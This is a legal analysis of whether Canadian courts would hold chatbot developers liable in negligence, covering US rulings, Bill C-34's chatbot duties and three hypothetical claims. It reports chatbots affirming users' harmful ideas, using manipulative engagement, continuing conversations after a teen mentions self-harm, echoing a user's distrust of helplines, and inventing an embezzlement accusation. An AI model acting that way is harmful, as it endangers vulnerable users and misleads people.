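The parents' negligence claim is helped by California's Civil Code, which makes people generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Under *Rowland v Christian* (1968), judges then consider whether there is a good reason to make an exception. As OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, claimants have a harder task if they say only that a company should have protected them from somebody else.

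Social media cases may also indicate how American courts will treat chatbots. In 2023, a federal judge in California examined individual features of social media platforms rather than deciding whether the platforms as a whole were products. The judge allowed some claims about features such as age verification and parental controls to proceed. Information Age reports that in March 2026 a California jury found against Meta and YouTube for designing platforms that were dangerous for young people. Chatbot claimants can cite these cases to argue that a design can be defective even if no particular message is to blame, although social networks mostly carry other people's words and a chatbot generates its own.

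American claims over false information have been less successful. In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT gave a journalist a made-up embezzlement accusation against a radio host, and the journalist quickly discovered that it was false. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, relying partly on its warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes. She also rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes was negligent in itself. *Walters* was a defamation case, so it offers little guidance on bodily injury, but a developer would cite it against the woman in claim B.

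### How much weight a Canadian judge would give them

Canadian judges often consider American decisions on new questions, though those decisions do not bind them. *Garcia* would probably be most useful to the boy for its distinction between an app's design and the ideas its chatbot expresses. That reasoning does not depend on anything peculiar to Florida law, and it fits how Ontario's courts have handled claims against social media companies. The ruling on Google could also interest a Canadian judge deciding whether to let a claim proceed against the supplier of a model used in another company's product.

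*Garcia* is much less persuasive on duty because Florida's test depends heavily on foreseeable risk, whereas the Anns/Cooper test also requires proximity. California law poses a similar problem because it starts with a general duty and looks for exceptions, while a Canadian claimant with a novel case has to establish the duty.

American product rulings also need careful handling. In *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused his injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A Californian jury could therefore find a chatbot defective on evidence that would not prove negligence in Ontario. Juries do not normally give reasons either, so even a large verdict in *Raine* would give a Canadian judge little legal reasoning to follow.

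*Garcia* decided only that the claims could proceed, but a Canadian judge hearing a motion to strike would be deciding much the same thing, so the early stage of the American cases is less of a problem. The evidence from the American litigation may also matter more than the rulings. Internal documents about what a company knew could show foreseeability or carelessness under Canadian law, regardless of how an American judge assessed them.

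### The laws side by side

The table leaves out AB 316, which removes a defence without creating a duty. The row on Canadian negligence applies only if a court eventually recognises the duty.

| Law | Who owes the duty | To whom | What triggers liability | Who enforces it | Are the injured paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Social networks, search services and pornography providers, including some chatbots | Users in the UK as a group | Failing to assess or reduce the risks the Act covers | Ofcom | No |
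| Australia's digital duty of care, from about late 2027 | Online services, including chatbots, unless they are low-risk | People in Australia who use them | Failing to take appropriate action to keep the service safe | The eSafety Commissioner, and people who sue | Yes, if they prove that a breach harmed them |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Manufacturers, including developers of software and components | Any individual who suffers a covered type of damage | A defective product, even without carelessness | Injured people, in national courts | Yes, but not for pure economic loss |
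| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Users in California, with extra duties to known minors | Breaking one of the statute's specific rules | People who suffer an injury from the violation | Yes: actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| American negligence and product law | Developers, if the state's law recognises the claim | Mainly people at foreseeable risk | Carelessness or, for many product claims, a defect | Injured people or their families | Yes, if they win or settle |
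| Canadian negligence law outside Quebec | Developers of chatbots offered directly to the public | Users in a sufficiently close relationship | Carelessness that causes foreseeable harm | Injured people | Yes, if they also prove breach, causation and damage |

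## Canada's online safety bills and their effect on negligence claims

Canada has no statute in force that sets safety duties specifically for chatbot companies. Since 2022 the government has introduced three bills on AI or online harm. Two died before becoming law, and the third, Bill C-34, was before a House of Commons committee in early December 2026. The bill would not give the boy in claim A a right to sue, but a judge hearing his negligence claim could take it into account.

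### The two bills that died in January 2025

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Businesses responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm, monitor their safeguards, publish a plain description of each system, and tell the minister if a system was likely to cause material harm. The bill defined harm to include physical and psychological injury, property damage and an individual's economic loss. In principle, that covered both the $40,000 loss in claim B and the boy's injury. But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, so it was unclear whether it would apply to a general-purpose chatbot. The minister proposed amendments in 2023 to clarify this, but the committee studying the bill never finished its work.

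Bill C-63, introduced in February 2024, would have enacted an Online Harms Act for social media. According to CFJC Today's *AI chatbots changing online threat landscape as Ottawa reviews legislation* (2025), companies would have had to explain how they planned to reduce the risks on their platforms, protect children, and remove two kinds of sexual content within 24 hours. The researcher Helen Hayes pointed out that the bill did not cover stand-alone systems such as ChatGPT. It would therefore have done little for the boy even if Parliament had passed it.

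Both bills died on January 6, 2025, when the Governor General prorogued Parliament at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and any government bills that have not passed.

### Which chatbots Bill C-34 would cover

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It would enact the Digital Safety Act, which contains the duties, and a second statute creating a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s Bill C-34* (2026) reproduces the definition of a chatbot service, which has five parts. The service must be an AI system that:

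1. communicates over the internet;
2. is publicly accessible in Canada through a website or an application;
3. gives adaptive, human-like responses in a conversational format;
4. can be used over multiple interactions to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as friendship, intimacy or therapeutic support;
5. generates responses that its developer or operator has not fully determined in advance.

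The fourth part of the definition will probably be the most disputed. It depends on what people can do with the system, so a company that advertises a homework assistant could be covered if teenagers can also treat it as a friend. A simple customer-service bot with scripted answers would not be covered. *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, a blog post by arcanistzed, objects that the bill does not clearly cover AI that people use through a device instead of a website or an application. A talking toy might be an example.

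The duties apply only to services that meet the definition and are also "regulated". Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) explains that a service becomes regulated if it has more users than a threshold set by regulation or if the federal cabinet designates it. The government has not set the threshold. A companion app with a few thousand teenage users might not be subject to the duties unless cabinet designated it.

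The duties also fall on the operator of a service, who is not always the developer. In claim A the company is both. If the boy had used the study app instead, the app's owner would be the operator, and a developer that had only supplied the model would apparently have no duties under the Act. Neither would a developer that published a model's weights for others to run. Negligence law would remain the main source of any obligation those developers had to the boy.

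### What a chatbot company would have to do

The bill's central obligation is a "duty to act responsibly", which would require a company to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content. The bill divides harmful content into seven categories. The one most relevant to claim A is content that advocates or counsels self-harm, disordered eating or suicide and could, in context, lead a child to do one of those things. Under the bill's wording, a 16-year-old appears to count as a child.

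A more specific rule applies to emergencies. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone else, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to an appropriate crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them interact with a human being. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the rule as almost certainly a response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

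The company must also take adequate measures to reduce the risk of four kinds of harmful behaviour by the chatbot, and regulations could add others:

- posing as a human, or otherwise deceiving users about being an AI system;
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice that a user could reasonably be expected to rely on;
- using "manipulative engagement techniques" to encourage an emotional attachment that may lead the user to withdraw socially or disconnect from reality;
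- encouraging self-harm, suicide or acts that could cause death or serious injury.

The rule on emotional attachment comes close to the boy's main complaint, that weeks of sympathetic conversation deepened his distress. He would still have to show that the company's techniques were manipulative, and the bill does not appear to define "manipulative". Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, told The Canadian Press (*Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed*, 2026) that Ottawa should do more about chatbots' tendency to affirm whatever users say, which he thinks can be dangerous for people with delusions. A chatbot that agreed with a user's worst ideas without creating emotional attachment would fall outside that rule unless it also encouraged serious harm.

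The emergency rule applies only once the user has expressed one of the listed thoughts or intentions. Someone might write for weeks about feeling worthless before saying anything that clearly qualified. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, wants companies to be required to recognise signs of distress, refer the user to help and end the conversation. The bill requires them only to interrupt it, which avoids the danger of cutting the user off suddenly.

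The bill offers very little to the woman in claim B. The rule on licensed professionals would apply if the chatbot had claimed to be a chartered accountant, but not if it had given a confident wrong answer about tax without making that claim.

The bill's best-known measure, a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, does not apply to chatbots, so it would not have stopped the boy from opening his chatbot account.

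### Disclosure of police-notification rules

Every regulated chatbot company would have to publish a digital safety plan and submit it to the Commission. The company would have to assess the risks of harmful content and behaviour in the plan, describe its safeguards and how well they work, and report how many complaints users made and how it responded. It would also have to describe the resources it devotes to compliance and any relevant research it has done.

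The plan must also set out the company's criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the RCMP or another police force when content gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm. The company must include statistics on the notifications it makes. Osler describes this as a requirement to disclose any existing criteria, not to adopt new ones. DLA Piper likewise contrasts the bill's emphasis on disclosure with a duty to report incidents.

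This leaves the bystander in claim C with a weak argument. Suppose the company had published a rule that staff would call the police about any credible threat, and then ignored a threat that plainly met it. She could use the rule as evidence of carelessness, but she would first have to establish that the company owed her a duty. If the company had published a plan with no criteria for calling the police, it would have complied with the Act on this point. The emergency rule would not help her, because it requires the company to direct the user to a crisis service but not to warn anyone else.

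According to Osler, the bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, although regulations could require technology that stops people from uploading child sexual abuse material. Companies would still need some automatic detection, because a chatbot cannot interrupt a crisis conversation without recognising it. That need would not settle whether a person must then review the conversation.

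### Penalties without compensation

The Commission could penalise a company up to $10 million or 3% of its group's gross global revenue, whichever is greater. For a group with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. DLA Piper notes that each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. For more serious misconduct, such as defying an order of the Commission, a court could fine the company up to $20 million or 5% of revenue. *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* (McNaughton, Kalinoski and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company could defend itself by proving due diligence.

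The boy would receive none of this money. McCarthy Tétrault concludes that the bill creates no "general civil cause of action" against platforms for online harms. His parents could make a submission to the Commission about the chatbot's behaviour, and the Commission could order the company to change its practices, but not to pay for his treatment.

The government has included a right to sue in a bill when it wanted one. Part of Bill C-27 would have let individuals claim damages for breaches of a new privacy statute, once the privacy regulator or a tribunal had found against the company. AIDA, in the same bill, contained no such right. A judge could reasonably infer that the government also deliberately left a right to sue out of Bill C-34.

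Bill C-34 would not necessarily abolish negligence claims, because courts presume that a statute leaves existing common-law rights in place unless it clearly removes them. Neither Osler nor McCarthy Tétrault mentions a clause in the bill that would remove or expressly preserve these claims. An amendment preserving them, like the provision in California's SB 243, would prevent a company from arguing that the Act had replaced the common law.

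### What Parliament has yet to decide

MPs began debating the bill at second reading on October 21 and then sent it to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, which began hearings in mid-November. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, appeared on December 1. On December 5, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) reported that only one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so the government can decide which amendments pass. The Senate would then have to approve the bill.

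Most of the public argument has been about the age limit. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the committee that the limit was unlikely to work and vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. But in his opening statement, he also supported the duty to act responsibly and the duty to design services with children in mind (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). OpenMedia, a digital rights group, takes a similar position. It wants the committee to drop the age limits and focus on a duty of care for all users, with a stronger one for young people (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). It also wants companies to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression, and the Commission to be more independent of cabinet.

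Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, advised the previous government on Bill C-63. She said in 2025 that its basic structure was sound but that it should cover a wider range of AI-enabled harm. Bill C-34 largely does what she suggested. She has now asked the committee to postpone the age limit until the Commission can assess companies' safety plans. She also wants the bill to require those plans to address topics including addictive design and "interactive safeguards". She was discussing social media, but if MPs extended this requirement to chatbots, the boy could cite it as evidence that a chatbot's design can itself be a hazard.

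The most important criticism for negligence claims is that the bill leaves so much to be decided later. Geist counts 50 key decisions still to be made, 19 by cabinet and 31 by the Commission. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) lists chatbot design among the matters that depend on future rules. The word "adequate" appears throughout the duties, but it would give a judge little precise guidance until regulations or guidelines explain it.

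In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026), a Conservative MP cites the government's estimate that it will take 12 to 18 months or more before the regulator is in place and issuing rules or guidance. DLA Piper thinks the changes are probably several years away even if Parliament acts quickly. The Act would generally not apply to conduct before its duties came into force, so people already injured by chatbots would have to rely on existing law.

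### How a breach of the Act would count in a negligence case

The leading authority on statutes and negligence is the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Saskatchewan Wheat Pool v. Canada* (1983). A grain company had delivered insect-infested grain to the Canadian Wheat Board, and the Canada Grain Act prohibited such deliveries. The Board sued for its losses based on the breach of the statute alone, without alleging that the company had been careless.

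The Board lost. Justice Dickson, writing for the Court, refused to recognise a tort of breaching a statute or to treat every unexcused breach as negligence. He held that courts should instead consider the breach as part of an ordinary negligence claim. The breach may be evidence of carelessness, and the wording of the statute may help the judge decide what a reasonable person would have done.

Suppose the Digital Safety Act were in force and the company's chatbot failed to interrupt the boy when he said he wanted to hurt himself. He could not win a negligence claim just by proving that failure and his injury. But the judge could treat the emergency rule as good evidence of what a reasonable chatbot company does, and the company would have to explain why it did not follow the rule.

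In *Saskatchewan Wheat Pool*, Dickson also wrote, in a passage that Alexi reproduces, that if the defendant owed no duty of care at common law, a breach of penal legislation outside the industrial field should not affect civil liability unless the statute provides for it. The boy would therefore need to establish a duty before his evidence of the breach could help him. The woman and the bystander have weaker arguments for a duty, and they could not rely on the Act to make up for that.

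It is less certain whether the Act could help establish the duty itself. Mondaq's *The Second Opinion* notes that *Saskatchewan Wheat Pool* dealt with how statutes affect the standard of care, and left open how statutory duties affect the duty of care. In a 2003 case against Johnson & Johnson, the Ontario Court of Appeal accepted that a statutory requirement "can inform a common law duty of care" (Alexi's *What is the test for a motion to sustain a common law*). *Livent* later included statutory obligations among the factors relevant to proximity. A judge could therefore use the Act as one reason to recognise a duty, but would still have to apply the Anns/Cooper test.

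An exception applies if the legislature intended people to enforce a statutory right by suing. The British Columbia Court of Appeal described it in *Koubi v Mazda* (2012), quoted in part in Alexi's *Is there a cause of action at common law*. The court looks at the legislation as a whole. Bill C-34 has a specialised regulator, large penalties and no mention of damages, so the boy would find it very hard to show that Parliament intended users to sue for breaches.

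The result is similar in Quebec, where the Civil Code applies instead of the common law of negligence. In *St. Lawrence Cement v Barrette* (2008), the Supreme Court held that breaking a statutory rule is not automatically a civil fault under Article 1457 of the Code.

### When a company has followed the rules

Complying with the Act might not prove that a company took reasonable care, as the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Ryan v. Victoria (City) et al* (1999) shows. Murray Ryan's motorcycle tyre was caught in a four-inch gap. The regulations permitted a gap as narrow as two and a half inches and did not require the railways to fill it. The railways knew or ought to have known about three similar accidents involving two-wheeled vehicles from 1982 to 1986. They could have narrowed the gap or fitted a filler, and the Court found them negligent for doing neither.

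The Court held that the statutory and common-law standards apply together. Complying with a statute can satisfy both, but it does not remove the obligation to act reasonably. Compliance is stronger evidence of reasonable care when the rules prescribe exact precautions, and weaker when they leave the company a choice or when unusual circumstances arise.

Under that approach, the vaguer parts of Bill C-34 would give a company little protection. If the only rule is that safeguards must be "adequate", the company has to decide what that requires, much as the railways decided how wide to make the gap. The emergency rule is more detailed, so following it would protect the company more. But if the company's records showed that many teenagers closed the crisis message and resumed the same conversation within a minute, the company would know that the required precaution was not working for those users,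 and a judge might expect it to try something else.

If the Commission had examined a company's safety plan and approved its safeguards as adequate, a judge might hesitate to call them careless. The company would have a strong argument if the Commission had seen all the relevant tests and considered distressed teenagers specifically, but a weak one if the Commission had relied on incomplete information or approved the plan before the company discovered the danger.

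### Would a regulator make a common-law duty unnecessary?

Howardalaw describes the bill as a way to prevent harm through public regulation, rather than leaving parents to sue technology companies after their children have been hurt. A developer could use that description to argue against a duty of care on policy grounds. The argument would be that Parliament has considered the problem, chosen a regulator and set the penalties, so judges should not add a parallel system in which each province's courts develop their own safety rules.

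The company could cite *Seneca College v Bhadauria* (1981) as precedent. Pushpa Bhadauria alleged that an Ontario college had repeatedly refused to interview her for teaching jobs because of her ethnic origin. The Ontario Court of Appeal was prepared to recognise a new tort of discrimination. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that decision because Ontario's Human Rights Code already set out a comprehensive scheme for such complaints.

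The comparison fails on compensation, because the Human Rights Code let people in Bhadauria's position seek a personal remedy, including money, and the Digital Safety Act would not. If courts refused to recognise a duty of care, an injured boy would receive no payment from the company unless he had another legal claim, such as one in contract. A fine payable to the government would not compensate him, so it counts for little as an existing remedy when a judge weighs residual policy.

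*Jones v Tsige* (2012) is a better guide. Winnie Tsige, a bank employee, had looked at Sandra Jones's banking records at least 174 times over four years. Tsige argued that privacy statutes left no room for a new common-law claim. The Ontario Court of Appeal disagreed and recognised the tort of intrusion upon seclusion, a deliberate and highly offensive invasion of someone's privacy. It saw no sign in the existing statutes that legislators intended to stop the common law from developing. Several federal and provincial regulators already dealt with privacy at the time.

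The boy could go further and argue that the Act supports a duty. One of its stated purposes, quoted by McCarthy Tétrault, is to let people benefit from chatbots while making them less dangerous to users "and other persons". The behaviours listed in the Act describe the danger he faced in some detail, so the company could hardly call it unforeseeable. The Act would also require the company to give users safety guidelines, a way to report harmful behaviour and a person to contact. These direct dealings would make the relationship somewhat closer than the boy's account and weeks of conversation already made it.

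The company could cite *Cooper*, where the Supreme Court refused to find a duty to individual investors in a statute meant to protect the public. But *Cooper* involved a claim against the regulator, whose only connection with the investors came from the statute. The boy dealt directly with the company, so he does not need the Act to create a relationship. *Cooper* would be a much greater obstacle if he sued the Digital Safety Commission for acting too slowly.

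*Legislation and Civil Liability* (1984), an article prompted by *Saskatchewan Wheat Pool*, notes that when a statute does not address civil claims, the court must decide what effect to give it and may consider the policy behind it. The policy behind Bill C-34 is to make chatbots safer, and a duty to compensate injured users would further that policy. Tessari L'Allié thinks the lawsuits already under way show companies that weak safeguards have consequences, and also put pressure on legislators to act.

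The regulatory argument is stronger in claim C. Parliament would have considered when companies should notify the police and chosen to make them disclose their criteria, "if any", without requiring them to have any. A judge who then imposed a general duty to report dangerous users would be adding the obligation that Parliament had left out. The reference to "other persons" in the Act's purposes would help the bystander show that the risk to her was foreseeable, but it probably would not overcome Parliament's choice.

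Before the bill passes, a developer might also argue that judges should wait for Parliament. That argument is weak because two earlier bills died and this one could change substantially.

### Why the provinces could create a right to sue

Section 92(13) of Canada's Constitution Act, 1867, gives the provinces legislative power over "property and civil rights", which includes most private disputes over contracts and injuries. Negligence law is therefore mainly a provincial matter, even when the defendant must also follow federal rules.

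Parliament's powers include passing criminal laws and regulating communications that cross provincial borders. It can sometimes attach a right to sue to a valid federal scheme. In *General Motors v City National Leasing* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a federal provision that let people claim damages for certain breaches of competition law, because the right to sue was sufficiently connected to the wider scheme. Parliament could try to justify a similar right in the Digital Safety Act. The broader that right, the more it would look like an attempt to rewrite provincial negligence law.

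A province could create the right without tying it to a federal scheme. Its legislature could declare that companies offering chatbots to people in the province owe them a duty of care, and could decide whether the duty covers financial loss or injured bystanders. It could also change the rules of proof, perhaps by adopting the British Columbia Law Institute's proposal on inferring carelessness. The same statute could require companies to report violent threats, as Kyla Lee has suggested for British Columbia.

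Provinces have already created such rights in related areas. Since January 2024, a British Columbia statute has let people claim damages from someone who shares their intimate images without consent. The province's tobacco legislation lets the government sue manufacturers for the cost of treating smokers, with special rules that make causation easier to prove. Tobacco companies challenged that law as unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 2005.

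In March 2024 British Columbia introduced a bill that would have given the government a similar right to recover the public costs of other harmful products and services. The government intended the bill to cover social media companies, among others, but put it on hold the following month after several large platforms agreed to talks about online safety. The episode shows that a province can use the threat of liability as a bargaining tool, but the bill would not have compensated a user injured by a chatbot, because the money would have gone to the government.

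A provincial law would have to concern people or events sufficiently connected to the province, and a federal statute would prevail if the two conflicted. For example, a provincial rule requiring companies to report threats might conflict with federal privacy law if it demanded disclosures that federal law prohibits. A right for injured users to claim damages would be easier to reconcile with Bill C-34, since a company could obey both laws. The main practical drawback is that a user in Ontario might have a right that a user in Manitoba lacked.

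### Claim A with and without the Act

Suppose the boy talks to the chatbot for six weeks. In the fourth week he first says he is thinking of harming himself. The chatbot replies sympathetically and continues the conversation, and he is injured two weeks later. The table compares his position if this happens now and if it happens after the Digital Safety Act is fully in force and the company's service is regulated.

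| Question | Without the Act | With the Act in force |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm foreseeable? | Probably, given the developers' published tests and user data | Very probably, because the Act also lists the danger and the company must publish its own risk assessment |
| Was the relationship close enough? | Probably, because of his account and weeks of personal conversation | Probably, with some further support from the company's statutory obligations to users |
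| Does policy rule out a duty? | The company can say that Parliament should decide | The company can say that Parliament has decided, but the Act pays him nothing |
| Was the company careless? | He relies on experts, industry practice and the company's records | He can also rely on the failure to interrupt him in the fourth week |
| Did carelessness cause the injury? | He must prove that reasonable care would probably have prevented it | He must prove the same thing |
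| Who pays him? | The company, if he wins | The company, if he wins in negligence |

The Act would help the plaintiff most in proving carelessness. At present, he would need expert evidence that a reasonable company would have interrupted the conversation. With the Act in force, he could start by pointing to a rule Parliament wrote for this situation. The company would then have to explain its failure, perhaps by showing that its detection system was as good as any available and had missed an ambiguous message.

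The emergency rule would not cover the first three weeks, before he expressed any thought of self-harm. For that period he would have to rely on the rule against manipulative engagement techniques, which is less precise, or on ordinary negligence. A company that interrupted him in the fourth week could still be liable if its design had already made him seriously worse.

He would also find it easier to survive a motion to strike. Before he had access to any internal documents, he could learn from the published safety plan what risks the company had identified, what research it had done and how well its safeguards worked. DLA Piper warns companies that these plans could provide a "roadmap" for class actions if their safeguards prove inadequate. The plans may be less useful if companies learn to write them vaguely.

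Causation would still be difficult to prove. The boy would have to show that an interruption in the fourth week would probably have led him to speak to someone, or otherwise kept him safe. The same problem arises in the California lawsuit over Alice Carrier's death. Her mother wants the court to order "hard stops" in conversations about self-harm, but the complaint also alleges that Alice distrusted helplines and that ChatGPT came to echo her distrust. OpenAI could argue that someone who distrusted helplines would have ignored a referral. Her mother could answer that ChatGPT had reinforced the distrust that made a referral less likely to work.
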